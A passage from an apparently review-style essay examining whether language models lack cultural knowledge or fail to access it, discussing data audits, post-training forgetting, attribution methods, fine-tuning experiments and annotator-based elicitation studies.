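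Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens in CulturaX, but only the prompts in the post-training data. A longer text has more chances to mention something cultural. Suppose every 100-word passage had a 12 percent chance of containing a cultural reference. A 100-word prompt would then have a 12 percent chance of counting as cultural, and an 800-word document would have a 64 percent chance. Length alone could produce the whole gap between Dolci and CulturaX. The real effect is probably smaller, because Command-A may not label a long document cultural if it contains only a passing mention.

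Because the audit leaves out the answers, it also misses cultural content in answers to prompts that have none. A request for a wedding story may lead to a white dress and a church, and training on many such answers could teach a model which culture to treat as normal. The researchers reason that a cultural prompt calls for a cultural answer, and they describe their count as optimistic, but their reasoning doesn't cover prompts like this one.

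ShareLM offers a fairer comparison, because the researchers labelled only the users' side of those conversations. About 24 percent of it is cultural, twice the share in Dolci and about 30 times the share in OpenThoughts. Post-training data therefore seem to contain a smaller share of cultural content than people's requests, but the gap for Dolci is far smaller than the one between 65 and 12 percent.

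The label also covers more than cultural knowledge. Command-A was instructed to label a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean as general culture, whatever the passage is about. Across the three main post-training sets and ShareLM, 95 percent of translation requests were labeled cultural, and these made up over a quarter of all cultural prompts.

People found the culture label hard to apply. Three native speakers labelled 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset in each of six languages, with Chinese in both scripts. Their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 (French) to 0.57 (Korean), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Command-A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 (traditional Chinese) to 0.61 (Hindi). Agreement on places was much higher, mostly above 0.7. The culture scores slightly understate agreement, because two people who agree that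 a prompt is cultural but choose different categories count as disagreeing.

In a second check, Command-A usually gave the expected label to prompts from four cultural benchmarks, but its instructions included examples from those benchmarks, which made the test easier. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 65 percent to under 1 percent, but they could affect smaller differences, such as the one between Dolci and UltraFeedback.

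### Which places the text covers

The sample from CulturaX contains 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each of the other languages. Real training corpora are far less even. Multilingual C4 (mC4), one of CulturaX's two sources, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The 65 percent figure is therefore closer to an average across languages than to the share in a model's training data.

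A few places account for much of the cultural content, and many others rarely appear. India ranks first in both CulturaX and Dolci, and the top 50 places in CulturaX include only one each from Africa, South America and North America. Equal sampling also affects this ranking, because India has many languages, each with its own documents in the sample, while most of Latin America shares the Spanish documents. In the English documents, the United States leads India by 18 percent to 8 percent. A sample in natural proportions would probably move the United States up and might bring in more of Latin America.

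Sahu and colleagues also added the languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest in each dataset. The number of places kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off. Adding translated data may not even increase the number of places. Countries that share a language can also be represented very unequally. In Portuguese, Brazil accounts for 74 percent of the cultural documents with a known place and Portugal for 11 percent. Angola and Mozambique are outside the top five, so each accounts for at most 0.7 percent.

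In *FineWeb-CLaR*, a newer corpus-wide audit, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) examined 30.9 billion web documents from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They inferred a region from the web address, which worked for about a quarter of the documents, and sorted samples of the text into 14 cultural topics. All 266 combinations of broad world region and topic had at least 50 documents, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

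An earlier version of their analysis found too little text about the Caribbean on every topic, but it used only about a fiftieth of the English documents. The gap disappeared when the researchers included the rest. Sahu and colleagues kept a far smaller share of the English text, so some places that look rare in their sample may have plenty of text in the full corpus.

Al Ghussin and colleagues still found gaps when they looked at individual pairs of language and country. About 10 percent of the combinations of pair and topic had fewer than 50 documents. Chichewa in Malawi had only 546 documents in total, and fewer than 50 on each of the 14 topics. They left out pairs with fewer than 500 usable documents, so the true share of gaps is probably higher. In a third of the pairs, more than half of the text came from a single website.

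The topic labels are weak here too. Agreement between two annotators was 0.25 on a similar scale, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answers only 22 percent of the time. The result for broad regions held when the researchers simulated errors at this rate. The audit makes it unlikely that whole regions are missing from web text, but it does not show that the text covers a particular custom, such as how people there receive a gift, because 50 documents on a topic can easily leave it out.

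Text in a culture's own language may describe other cultures. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) compared six Arabic corpora and found that Arabic Wikipedia was the most centred on the West, mostly because so many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news came second, and Twitter posts were among the least Western-centred. Adding Arabic text therefore helps a model learn about Arab culture only if the text is about that culture.

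### Does post-training erase what pretraining taught?

A model may retain knowledge of a custom even if later training never mentions it. Sahu and colleagues do not determine how much, if anything, models forget in such cases, but other researchers have tried to measure it.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, gave nearly 30 models the same multiple-choice questions before and after a stage of training. A question counts as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong after. Lucky guesses can also turn into wrong answers, so the researchers subtracted the share of questions on which this should happen by chance:

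chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here *k* is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70 to 60 percent, chance accounts for a change from right to wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent of the questions. If 15 percent changed from right to wrong, the other 11 percent would count as forgotten.

Forgetting was low to moderate overall, but culture was one of the worst-affected categories. Forgetting in that category spiked after instruction training, and also after reasoning training that started from a model that had only been pretrained. Larger models forgot less. These results are the best support for the post-training half of Sahu and colleagues' argument, but Harmon and colleagues point out that a newly wrong answer may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge that the model still holds. Some of the apparent forgetting was plainly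 due to format, as when models trained to reason about code answered with a number instead of an option's letter.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism, to see what the models would lose. The training used everyday dilemmas with two options, one for each side. The models soon chose the favoured side by default. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when prompted to, including in dilemmas about work and family, which the training had left out.

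In most of these failures, the models also failed to recognise which option expressed the requested view, so they were not simply refusing. But some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, and training only on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability. Both results suggest that the knowledge was still there but had become harder to use, although the recognition training also showed the models what each view looks like.

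Ordinary post-training is rarely so one-sided, and a broad value is easier to relearn than a little-known custom. The experiment shows that post-training can block access to a cultural perspective, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

Later training may be a relatively important source of models' answers in some languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2-32B for phrases from its answers to moral questions in six languages. Most matches came from pretraining, but the non-English answers drew more on later stages than the English ones did. The paper suggests this is because English dominates the pretraining data. A matching phrase shows that the model was trained on the wording, but not that it learned its moral view from that document.

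### Tracing foods and clothes to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which cultural facts a model had memorised. They used OLMo-7B because anyone can search its training corpus, Dolma. The model is small and far behind current ones, so the percentages they reported are now mainly of historical interest.

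The researchers had the model complete sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 cultures, such as what the neighbour probably likes to eat at dinner or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic and extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different clothing items. They then used a three-step method, MEMOed, to determine whether the model had memorised the link between an item and a culture.

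1. It searches the corpus for documents that mention both, and calculates a signal for each one: signal = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures).
2. It counts the documents that pass a test based on this signal, and divides them by all the documents that contain the item. The result is the culture's contribution score for that item.
3. It compares the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. The link counts as memorised if a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

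For example, suppose a document contains the word "naan", mentions India six times and mentions other cultures three times. The signal is log₂(6/3) = 1. A signal of 0 or more means that India is mentioned at least as often as all other cultures combined. The document then counts if "naan" and "India" appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could read at once. With ten mentions of other cultures, the signal is log₂(6/10) = −0.74. When the signal is between −1 and 0, the document counts only if the two words are within two sentences of each other. With 15 mentions, the signal is −1.32 and the document does not count.

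The third step works badly for foods and clothes that several cultures share. If an item came up for *n* cultures, the highest-scoring culture can be at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average, so an item that came up for six or seven cultures can never pass, whatever the corpus contains. The researchers used a different rule for items that came up for five or fewer. If two cultures tie for the highest score, the item needs to have come up for at least 16 to pass.

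Some answers that look like confusion between cultures are correct. The study counts biryani as memorised for India but not for Pakistan, and the hijab for Iran but not for Saudi Arabia. So when the model gave a Pakistani neighbour biryani, the study recorded a dish borrowed from India, though biryani is just as much a Pakistani dish.

The researchers also asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture. MEMOed's labels matched their answers fairly well for clothing (0.85 out of 1) and less well for food (0.67). Some of the disagreement comes from items that are common in a culture without being typical of it, such as business suits in Japan.

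### Generic answers and missing ones

MEMOed classed 46 percent of the foods and 26 percent of the clothing items as memorised, counting each item once however often the model produced it. Counting every answer gives different results. In the table, "generic" items are those the model produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and jeans.

| Type of item | Different foods (%) | Different clothes (%) | Food answers (%) | Clothing answers (%) |
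|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture | 46 | 26 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Generic | 4 | 11 | 79 | 91 |
| Memorised for another culture | – | – | 11 | 4 |

The last row has no separate share of items because those items already count as memorised for the other culture. Most of the remaining items were looser descriptions, such as "long top".

The results for rare cultures suggest that the problem lies in the training data. The model produced no memorised foods for 13 of the 110 cultures and no memorised clothes for 65. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For cultures with less text about food, the model also produced more dishes from other cultures, possibly because it had learned none of their own.

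This evidence is indirect because MEMOed examines only items that the model produced, so it cannot detect a dish that the model stored but never mentioned in 300 completions. The contribution score is also biased against cultures with little text. It depends on a culture's share of all the documents about an item, so these cultures will seldom stand out for a dish they share with a larger one. This bias may explain part of the correlation with the number of documents.

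The generic answers suggest an access problem. The model connected the kimono with Japan in some completions, but it usually produced words like "shirt" and "jeans". Nearly all the generic clothing items appeared at least 1,000 times more often in the corpus than the memorised ones, and the model generally assigned more common items to more cultures. For cultures with memorised items, the model therefore held more specific knowledge than its typical answer showed, as the latency assumption predicts. Asking for a traditional garment might have brought out more of it.

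The amount of text about a country does not fully explain the share of memorised answers either. Memorised items made up 42 percent of the food answers for Mexico and almost 30 percent for India, but only 11.5 percent for China, which the corpus also covers well.

A generic answer isn't necessarily wrong. A neighbour from anywhere may well be wearing jeans, and 96 percent of the clothing answers for the United States were generic. The 91 percent figure therefore measures what the model tends to say, and only some of those answers are failures.

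Newer models also leave out details they have learned. Bhagat and colleagues based a set of questions on errors in model-written stories about India. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B did better on the questions drawn from their own stories than on the full set, so they had probably learned many of the facts their stories got wrong.

### Does more text lead to better answers?

Outside culture, researchers have directly linked a model's accuracy to the number of relevant documents in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses nanochat, a small model whose pretraining data are public, and counts the documents that contain the answer to each question. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Giving the model outside evidence made its accuracy depend less on how often the answer appeared.

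The same pattern seems to hold for cultural knowledge. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested six models on Bengali terms and found that accuracy rose with a term's popularity. But the models may have stored some of the rarer answers without being able to recall them, as with Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts.

A fact's presence in the training data does not show that a model has learned it. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) tests models on Danish culture using facts from Danish Wikipedia, which were almost certainly in their pretraining data. The paper argues that the test therefore measures whether models can retrieve such facts. But small models often fail to store facts from their training data, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it failed to retrieve it.

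More mentions in a corpus do not always help a model recognize a name. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, collected 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, dishes and other things, in Arabic and English. They asked models to pick out these names from short texts and compared the results with how often each name appeared in mC4. Models did best with Arab names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse with very rare names and, especially in Arabic, with names that appeared more than a million times.

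Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped". In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B correctly picked out 81 percent of the Arab places and 96 percent of the Western ones. In English, it picked out 98.6 and 99.9 percent. The answer was in the text both times, so the test measures reading more than memory. But the gap shrank from 15 points in Arabic to 1.3 in English, so missing knowledge of the places cannot explain much of it. Naous and Xu also trace part of the problem to how models split Arabic words into tokens.

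These results show that counting words in a corpus can mislead. A search for *makloube* will find many sentences unrelated to food, and so overstate how much a model could have learned about the dish. Searches can also miss relevant text. *LMEnt* (2025) notes that exact-string search handles different wordings of the same information poorly. It provides a corpus that labels every mention of a person, place or thing, so that researchers can find mentions however they are worded, and models trained on that corpus. Customs are harder to search for than names, because a traveller can describe a host putting a present aside without using any of the words in a search for Indonesian etiquette. An empty search result is therefore good evidence that a custom is missing from the corpus only if the search also covered other languages and other ways of describing the custom.

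## Fine-tuning with and without new cultural content

If fine-tuning a model on examples that contain no facts about Thailand improves its advice about Thailand, the model probably knew more about the country than its earlier answers showed. If the advice improves only when the examples describe Thai customs, the model probably had not learned those customs before.

Few training sets fit either case neatly. Training without new facts can raise a score by teaching the model the test's format or a general habit that suits it. Training with new facts does this too, so some of the gain may come from better use of what the model already knew.

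### Training a model on its own answers

The method of Xu and colleagues, CultureSPA (short for self-pluralising culture alignment), keeps outside facts about cultures out of the training data. It has four steps:

1. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct saw examples from 260 World Values Survey questions and wrote 13,000 new questions on the same 13 topics. The researchers discarded 153 of them.
2. The model answered each question once with no country in the prompt and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
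3. The researchers kept an answer only if naming the country had changed it. This left 62,127 answers, about 27 percent of the total.
4. They fine-tuned the model to give those answers when the prompt named the country.

They then tested the model on the survey itself. With *a* as the most common answer in a country and *r* as the model's answer, the score is

100 × (1 − √Σ(*a* − *r*)² / largest possible distance)

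The researchers also tried supplying knowledge by giving the untrained model, for each test question, the country's real answers to the five most similar survey questions. The table compares the two approaches for all 18 countries and for some of them.

| | Country named | Country named, after self-training | Country named, with five real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 countries | 66.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
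| Bolivia | 60.4 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| China | 65.5 | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| India | 63.1 | 63.9 | 69.3 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Nigeria | 60.5 | 62.8 | 58.6 |
| United States | 70.3 | 72.5 | 65.0 |

Self-training raised the average by only about 1 point. Prompting the untrained model to consider how the culture differs from others raised it slightly more, to 67.5, and combining the prompt with self-training added another 0.3. The prompt and the training may therefore bring out much the same knowledge.

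Self-training and real answers have the same average score, but their results differ by country. Real answers added 5 to 8 points for Bolivia, China, India and Thailand, while self-training added at most 2. The model seems to have lacked information about public opinion in these countries, or at least could not produce it when prompted to answer as a citizen. Real answers lowered the score for the United States, which the model surely has plenty of information about, so examples in the prompt can also make its answers worse.

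The small gain from self-training comes partly from choosing answers that changed with the country, not only from practice with survey questions. When the researchers trained on the same number of answers that had *not* changed, scores fell for Asian and African countries. This suggests that the model's shifts contain some real information about those countries. The training also lowered the score on a mathematics test by about 1 point.

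### Training a model to notice the cue

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method teaches a model to prefer local names, foods and places when a sentence calls for them, and to have no preference otherwise.

Each training example pairs a local item with a Western one, such as *sikhye*, a Korean drink, and espresso. The model scores both as endings to two sentences. One, about a typical Korean dessert drink, contains a cultural cue. The other, about drinking something alone at home, does not. The score is

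*s*(item | sentence) = log *P*(item | sentence) − α log *P*(item)

The second term stops espresso from winning just because it is a common word. Training then combines three goals. With the cue, it minimises

−log σ(*s*(local item) − *s*(Western item))

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the local item pulls ahead. Without the cue, it penalises any difference between the two scores. A third term keeps that difference from drifting far from its original value.

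The researchers trained four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters in ten language settings, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They measured bias as the percentage of pairs in which the Western item scored higher. For example, 30 local and 30 Western drinks make 900 pairs, so a score of 36 means the Western drink scored higher in 324 of them. The ideal score is 0 with a cue and 50 without one.

Averaged over all models and languages, the score with a cue fell from 43 to 24, while the score without one ended at 50.2. The researchers also tried two cultural prompts, adapted from Xu and colleagues, on two of the models. One gave the model a cultural background, and the other also told it to think about how that culture differs from Western ones.

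| | Llama 3.1 8B, cue | Llama 3.1 8B, no cue | Qwen3 8B, cue | Qwen3 8B, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.4 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Cultural background | 36.2 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Background and comparison | 36.9 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| CoCoA | 15.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 | 50.7 |

The prompts had almost no effect when the sentence contained a cue. This is partly to be expected, because the cue already pointed to the culture. The Llama model had also not been trained to follow instructions, but Qwen3 had, and the prompts did not help Qwen3 either.

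None of the test items or sentences appeared in training. If a model learns from other examples to rank *sikhye* above espresso, it must already have had some basis for treating *sikhye* as Korean. The result supports the latency assumption and shows that a model can fail a prompt despite having knowledge that training brings out.

The knowledge being tested may be quite shallow. Every comparison is between a local item and a Western one, so a model could do well by learning to avoid words that look or sound foreign. In Japanese, for example, most Western loanwords are written in a separate script. But script cannot be the whole explanation, because Korean normally uses the same script for local and Western words, and Llama's Korean score still fell from 47.0 to 3.6. Choosing between Korean and Japanese drinks would be a harder test.

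The gains also varied by language group, and the starting scores don't explain why. Llama's score fell by 31.8 points for Korean, Japanese and Chinese but by only 17.1 for five South Asian languages, although both groups started at about 39. The model may have stored less about South Asian foods and names, or it may process those languages less well.

### Training with cultural labels

In *CALM*, Shen and colleagues train what they call cultural self-awareness. They use "latent cultural signals" to mean features such as tone and indirectness, not latent knowledge in the sense used here.

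The method adds components to Qwen3-32B that separate the task in a text from its explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and forms of address, and from the latent signals. Training pulls the model's internal representations of texts from the same culture closer together and pushes those from different cultures apart. Other components combine the cultural features and pass them to small specialised networks. The model then writes itself a prompt, answers, and estimates which culture the answer reflects. If this estimate doesn't match its earlier one, it revises the answer once.

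| Test | CALM | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas: true or false statements about cultures | 89.1 | GPT-4, 93.1 |
| UniVaR: telling apart answers that express values | 23.0 | UniVaR's own model, 18.7 |
| CREHate: hate speech as people in five countries judge it | 83.7 | GPT-4, 78.2 |
| EMGSD: detecting stereotypes | 85.3 | BERT, 82.8 |

The scores for UniVaR and CREHate are accuracy, and those for the other two are F1, which combines precision and recall. They provide little evidence of where the knowledge came from, because Shen and colleagues trained the system with both answers to the tasks and labels for cultural groups, so it could learn from both. None of the comparison models is a plain Qwen3-32B trained on the same labels, so the results don't show what the extra components contributed.

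Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to the design rather than the size of the model. But on CultureAtlas, the same design scored 76.8 with Qwen3-8B, 81.2 with the 14B version and 89.1 with the 32B version. This increase with size fits the view that the method depends on what the model has already stored, though larger models are also better at learning from labels.

### The *Culture Funnel* experiments

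After their audit, Sahu and colleagues ran two training experiments on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. Both experiments used MDolci, a dataset of 3.1 million examples that the team made by translating 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages.

In one experiment, the researchers took Tiny Aya Global, which had already been through post-training, and trained it further on the 15 percent of MDolci that Command-A had tagged as cultural. In the other, they trained the pretrained base model on all of MDolci, once without tags and once with them. The tags gave each example's language, task, subject, place and type of cultural content. The researchers put them at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, then removed them from half of the prompts so that the model would learn to infer them.

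They tested the models on five benchmarks. NormAd's questions are about whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. BLEnD covers everyday facts, and BBQ tests for stereotypes. MGSM tests mathematics, and Global MMLU tests general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | NormAd | BLEnD | MGSM | Global MMLU | BBQ |
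|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| Change after cultural training | +0.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Base model trained on MDolci | 65.4 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Change with tags | +8.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +6.0 |

All of these results come from single runs, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

The cultural training barely improved scores on the three cultural benchmarks, NormAd, BLEnD and BBQ, and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. This is only weak evidence against the data claim, because the cultural subset contained little new material. MDolci consists of translations, so the 474,800 cultural examples probably come from only 7,000 to 8,000 different English prompts. Command-A also labelled ordinary translation requests as cultural, so many of these prompts may have taught the model nothing about any culture.

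Sahu and colleagues call these results disappointing and point to earlier studies that succeeded with data collected specifically for cultural training. They suggest that creating such data may work better than filtering a general dataset, which is plausible, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

### What the tags changed

The tags helped more, although they added no new passages about any culture. They may have added a little knowledge, since a place tag on a prompt about a festival indicates where people celebrate it. But the model's score on BLEnD fell slightly, and it should have risen if the model had learned many such facts from the tags.

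Results in the paper's appendix suggest that the tags mainly changed how the model answered. The 8-point gain on NormAd appeared only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, the tags lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7 percent. The contrast is sharper for models trained only on the original English prompts and tested in English:

| NormAd in English | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
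|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 48.2 | 69.2 |
| With tags | 64.0 | 68.9 |

The model without tags could reach 69 percent if it reasoned first, so it already had the knowledge and judgement it needed for those answers. The tags gave most of the same improvement without reasoning. This may be because the model writes the tags before its answer, so naming the country and the type of question works as a very short form of reasoning. Miao and colleagues found something similar when they told models to infer a user's background before choosing a unit.

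This makes the tag result better evidence for the latency assumption than for the data claim. Although the researchers changed the training data, the change seems mainly to have improved the model's access to knowledge it already had. The cultural tags may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers added every kind of tag at once. The improvement on Global MMLU suggests that some of the benefit was general.

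The BLEnD scores stayed flat even though the model held more knowledge than its local-language answers showed. Tiny Aya Global answered 32.7 percent of the questions about Assam correctly in English but only 7.7 percent in Assamese. The grading of local-language answers may explain some of this gap, but the model clearly held facts that it failed to give in Assamese. The cultural training raised the Assamese score only to 8.1 percent, so it did little to improve access to those facts.

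### Adding new cultural content

Of the published comparisons, *MELLA* (2025) comes closest to a test with matched training sets. It trained models to describe images in languages with little training data, using one dataset built to teach the language and another built to teach cultural knowledge.

Training on the language data made the descriptions more fluent, but the models still left out local people, places and objects or replaced them with something else. Training on the knowledge data helped the models name them but made their grammar worse. Training on both gave the most balanced results. This is what the data claim predicts, although the two datasets differed in more than their cultural content.

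Adding more cultural data is another way to separate content from format. A model should learn a format fairly early, so later gains probably come from content. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) found that an image model kept improving on cultural benchmarks as it was trained on more cultural examples. Gains were large in several languages with little training data, including 6.3 points in Tamil and 5.3 in Amharic. They were largest on subjects the new data covered well, which also suggests that the model was learning content.

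For text models, *CulFiT* (2025) reports gains of up to 8.8 percent on one test of cultural knowledge and 6.6 percent on CulturalBench. It used synthetic training data spread evenly over more than 100 countries. Without a matched training set that leaves out the cultural facts, we can't tell how much of the gains came from those facts.

New content can also have drawbacks. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained models on cultural values and found that adding material from NormAd made their answers for different cultures more distinct but lowered two of the models' scores on a general knowledge test. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the models becoming worse at following instructions, so a lower score on a knowledge test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost facts.

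Putting the content in the prompt avoids these drawbacks. When Tonga and colleagues gave models statements about daily life generated by GPT-4o, smaller models and those without instruction training gained most, while larger instruction-trained models had modest or mixed gains. The researchers suggest that the larger models already held much of this knowledge. Supplying knowledge worked better on these questions than trying to elicit it through step-by-step reasoning, which lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points on an Indonesian test and 4.6 on an Arab one.

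### More text in the local language

Continued pretraining gives an existing model more raw text to predict, often in one language. It can add far more content than fine-tuning on a few thousand questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), a study of spirits in Japanese folklore, lists seven earlier papers that found continued pretraining effective for teaching cultural knowledge.

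Newer comparisons give more mixed results. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) used general benchmarks and questions about Japanese culture to test models that had continued pretraining in Japanese. Most of them, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Swallow, scored higher than the models they were built from. But the extra training can make a model worse in Japanese, as it did with two Japanese versions of Qwen 32B. These models also had instruction training after the extra text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that text.

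*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared models adapted for India with the original models. The adapted models still knew more about American culture than about Indian culture. The most accurate of them, Sarvam-M 24B, did worse than its original model on questions about both countries. Prompting did not help either. A model that improves with neither prompting nor regional training may lack the cultural knowledge, and the regional data may not have contained it.

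Zhang and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from language ability in five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English, and the adaptation also narrowed the gap between the two languages on general questions. The knowledge gap, which corrects for language ability, rose for Greek and Polish but fell slightly for Persian and Arabic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adaptation added cultural knowledge for the two European languages but mostly improved language skills for the other two.

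The measure does not fully support that conclusion. The knowledge gap compares access in two languages, so it would not change if a model learned new facts about Iran and could use them equally well in Persian and English. It could also rise because a model got better at using facts it already knew in Greek. The researchers compared each adapted model with the average of several general models, not with the same model before adaptation, so some of the difference may predate the adaptation.

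*MSQA* reports a small experiment in which French models exposed to local material covered French culture better, which fits the claim that models lack cultural data. In its main experiments, asking a model repeatedly or asking how confident it was did not consistently close the gaps. This suggests that local data can help where repeated questions do not, but the French experiment covers only one language, which has plenty of text online.

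### What post-training takes away

Some cultural knowledge may need to be restored rather than added. Harmon and colleagues measured how much four sizes of Qwen2.5 forgot during instruction training. The table gives the percentage of questions each model forgot, corrected for chance.

| Subject | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Common sense | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
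| Logic | 10.9 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The larger models forgot less about common sense and logic, but not less about culture. This is a stronger sign of a specifically cultural loss than the trend across all the models in the study, where forgetting fell with size. The measure of forgetting leaves out questions that changed from wrong to right, so a model's total score could have stayed the same or risen.

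Training on material unrelated to culture can cause such losses. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons that seem to matter for cultural questions, many of them in layers 7 to 14. The researchers then trained parts of the model on two non-cultural tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Cultural scores hardly changed when the training steps were small. When the steps were five times as large, scores fell early if training changed the parts of the model with the most cultural neurons, and later if it changed parts with few or none. Post-training therefore does not have to damage cultural knowledge, and the risk depends partly on how strongly it changes the model. In one case, training the parts with the most cultural neurons also failed to improve performance on the training task, which suggests that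 the large steps did more general damage.

A change in behaviour can also look like forgetting. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a cultural norm or a person's preference. After instruction training, Llama became much more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more so, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to favour the norm. On a test that rewards following the norm, Llama would seem to have lost cultural knowledge and Mistral to have gained some, even if neither model's knowledge had changed.

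## Knowledge collected from members of a culture and from web search

To teach a model a custom it lacks, developers need a description of it. For cultures with little text online, they can ask people who grew up in them or let the model search the web while it answers. They can also use both approaches to test whether models already hold the cultural knowledge they fail to show, by measuring how much of what people know a model can already produce and how much a search adds.

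### Asking people for what a model lacks

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, looked for facts that matter to members of a culture but that models do not know. If researchers write all the questions, they may miss what members care about. If they extract facts from websites, models have probably seen those facts in training. The team therefore built CultureExplorer, a tool in which an annotator and a model (GPT-3.5) expand a tree of questions and answers together:

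1. The model takes a topic, such as gifts, and proposes up to five questions about it.
2. The annotator picks a question, edits it or writes a new one, and the model suggests up to five answers.
3. The model rates each of its own answers. If it gives an answer a probability of 0.4 or less of being correct, the tool marks the answer as uncertain.
4. The annotator corrects the answers, adds others and can open a new round of questions about any of them.

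In the paper's example, the model generates a question about Christmas gift customs in Indonesia. The annotator is a Muslim from Java, so she changes the question to one about Javanese gifts for Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends Ramadan. The new answers include *salam tempel*, small sums of money that elders give to children, usually as new banknotes in envelopes.

The researchers hired 19 Indonesians from 13 ethnolinguistic groups and 9 Nigerians from 7 groups through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Six of the nine Nigerians were Yoruba or from Yoruba subgroups, and none was listed as Hausa, one of the country's largest groups. The annotators contributed to three datasets:

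- **Model-written answers:** The model answered fixed questions about norms, and the researchers kept answers that annotators rated clearly better than others.
- **Answers to fixed questions:** Annotators saw the model's four best answers to the same questions and added up to four of their own.
- **Free answers:** Annotators wrote answers in CultureExplorer, where they could also choose and edit the questions.

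### A hundred attempts

Ziems and colleagues then tested seven models without the tool. They put each question to a model and kept asking for ten more examples until it had given 100. The score is

recall = reference answers found among the model's 100 / all reference answers

GPT-4o judged whether each reference answer appeared in the list. Its judgments matched those of one of the researchers in 64 of 75 cases. The table gives recall in percent, with Indonesia first and Nigeria second.

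| Model | Model-written answers | Answers to fixed questions | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 / 98 | 91 / 92 | 85 / 82 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 86 | 75 / 83 | 66 / 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89 / 82 | 72 / 79 | 61 / 70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79 / 71 | 43 / 61 | 37 / 61 |

The free answers were the hardest for nearly every model, as the researchers had intended. But DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, produced more than four fifths of them. This supports the latency assumption, because annotators had tried to write down things that AI did not know.

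However, allowing 100 attempts makes the test lenient. The judge accepted a match with any part of the list, and the researchers did not check how many of the items were true. A model that lists enough plausible customs will sometimes describe a real one by luck, especially a general one such as giving money in envelopes. *MSQA* found that the best of up to 32 sampled answers was often much better than a single answer, while the worst was much poorer. A user who asks once may therefore never see a fact that counts as recalled in this test.

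DeepSeek R1 missed 15 percent of the Indonesian answers and 18 percent of the Nigerian ones. One of the missed answers was *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together. Some such facts may be missing from the model's parameters, but a small follow-up shows how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. The researchers took 50 questions on which GPT-4o had missed at least one answer and gave them to GPT-4.5, a larger model, with a hint added. One question was about coming-of-age rituals, and the missing answer was Otu-Odu. The hint was that the researchers wanted initiation rituals for Igbo women.

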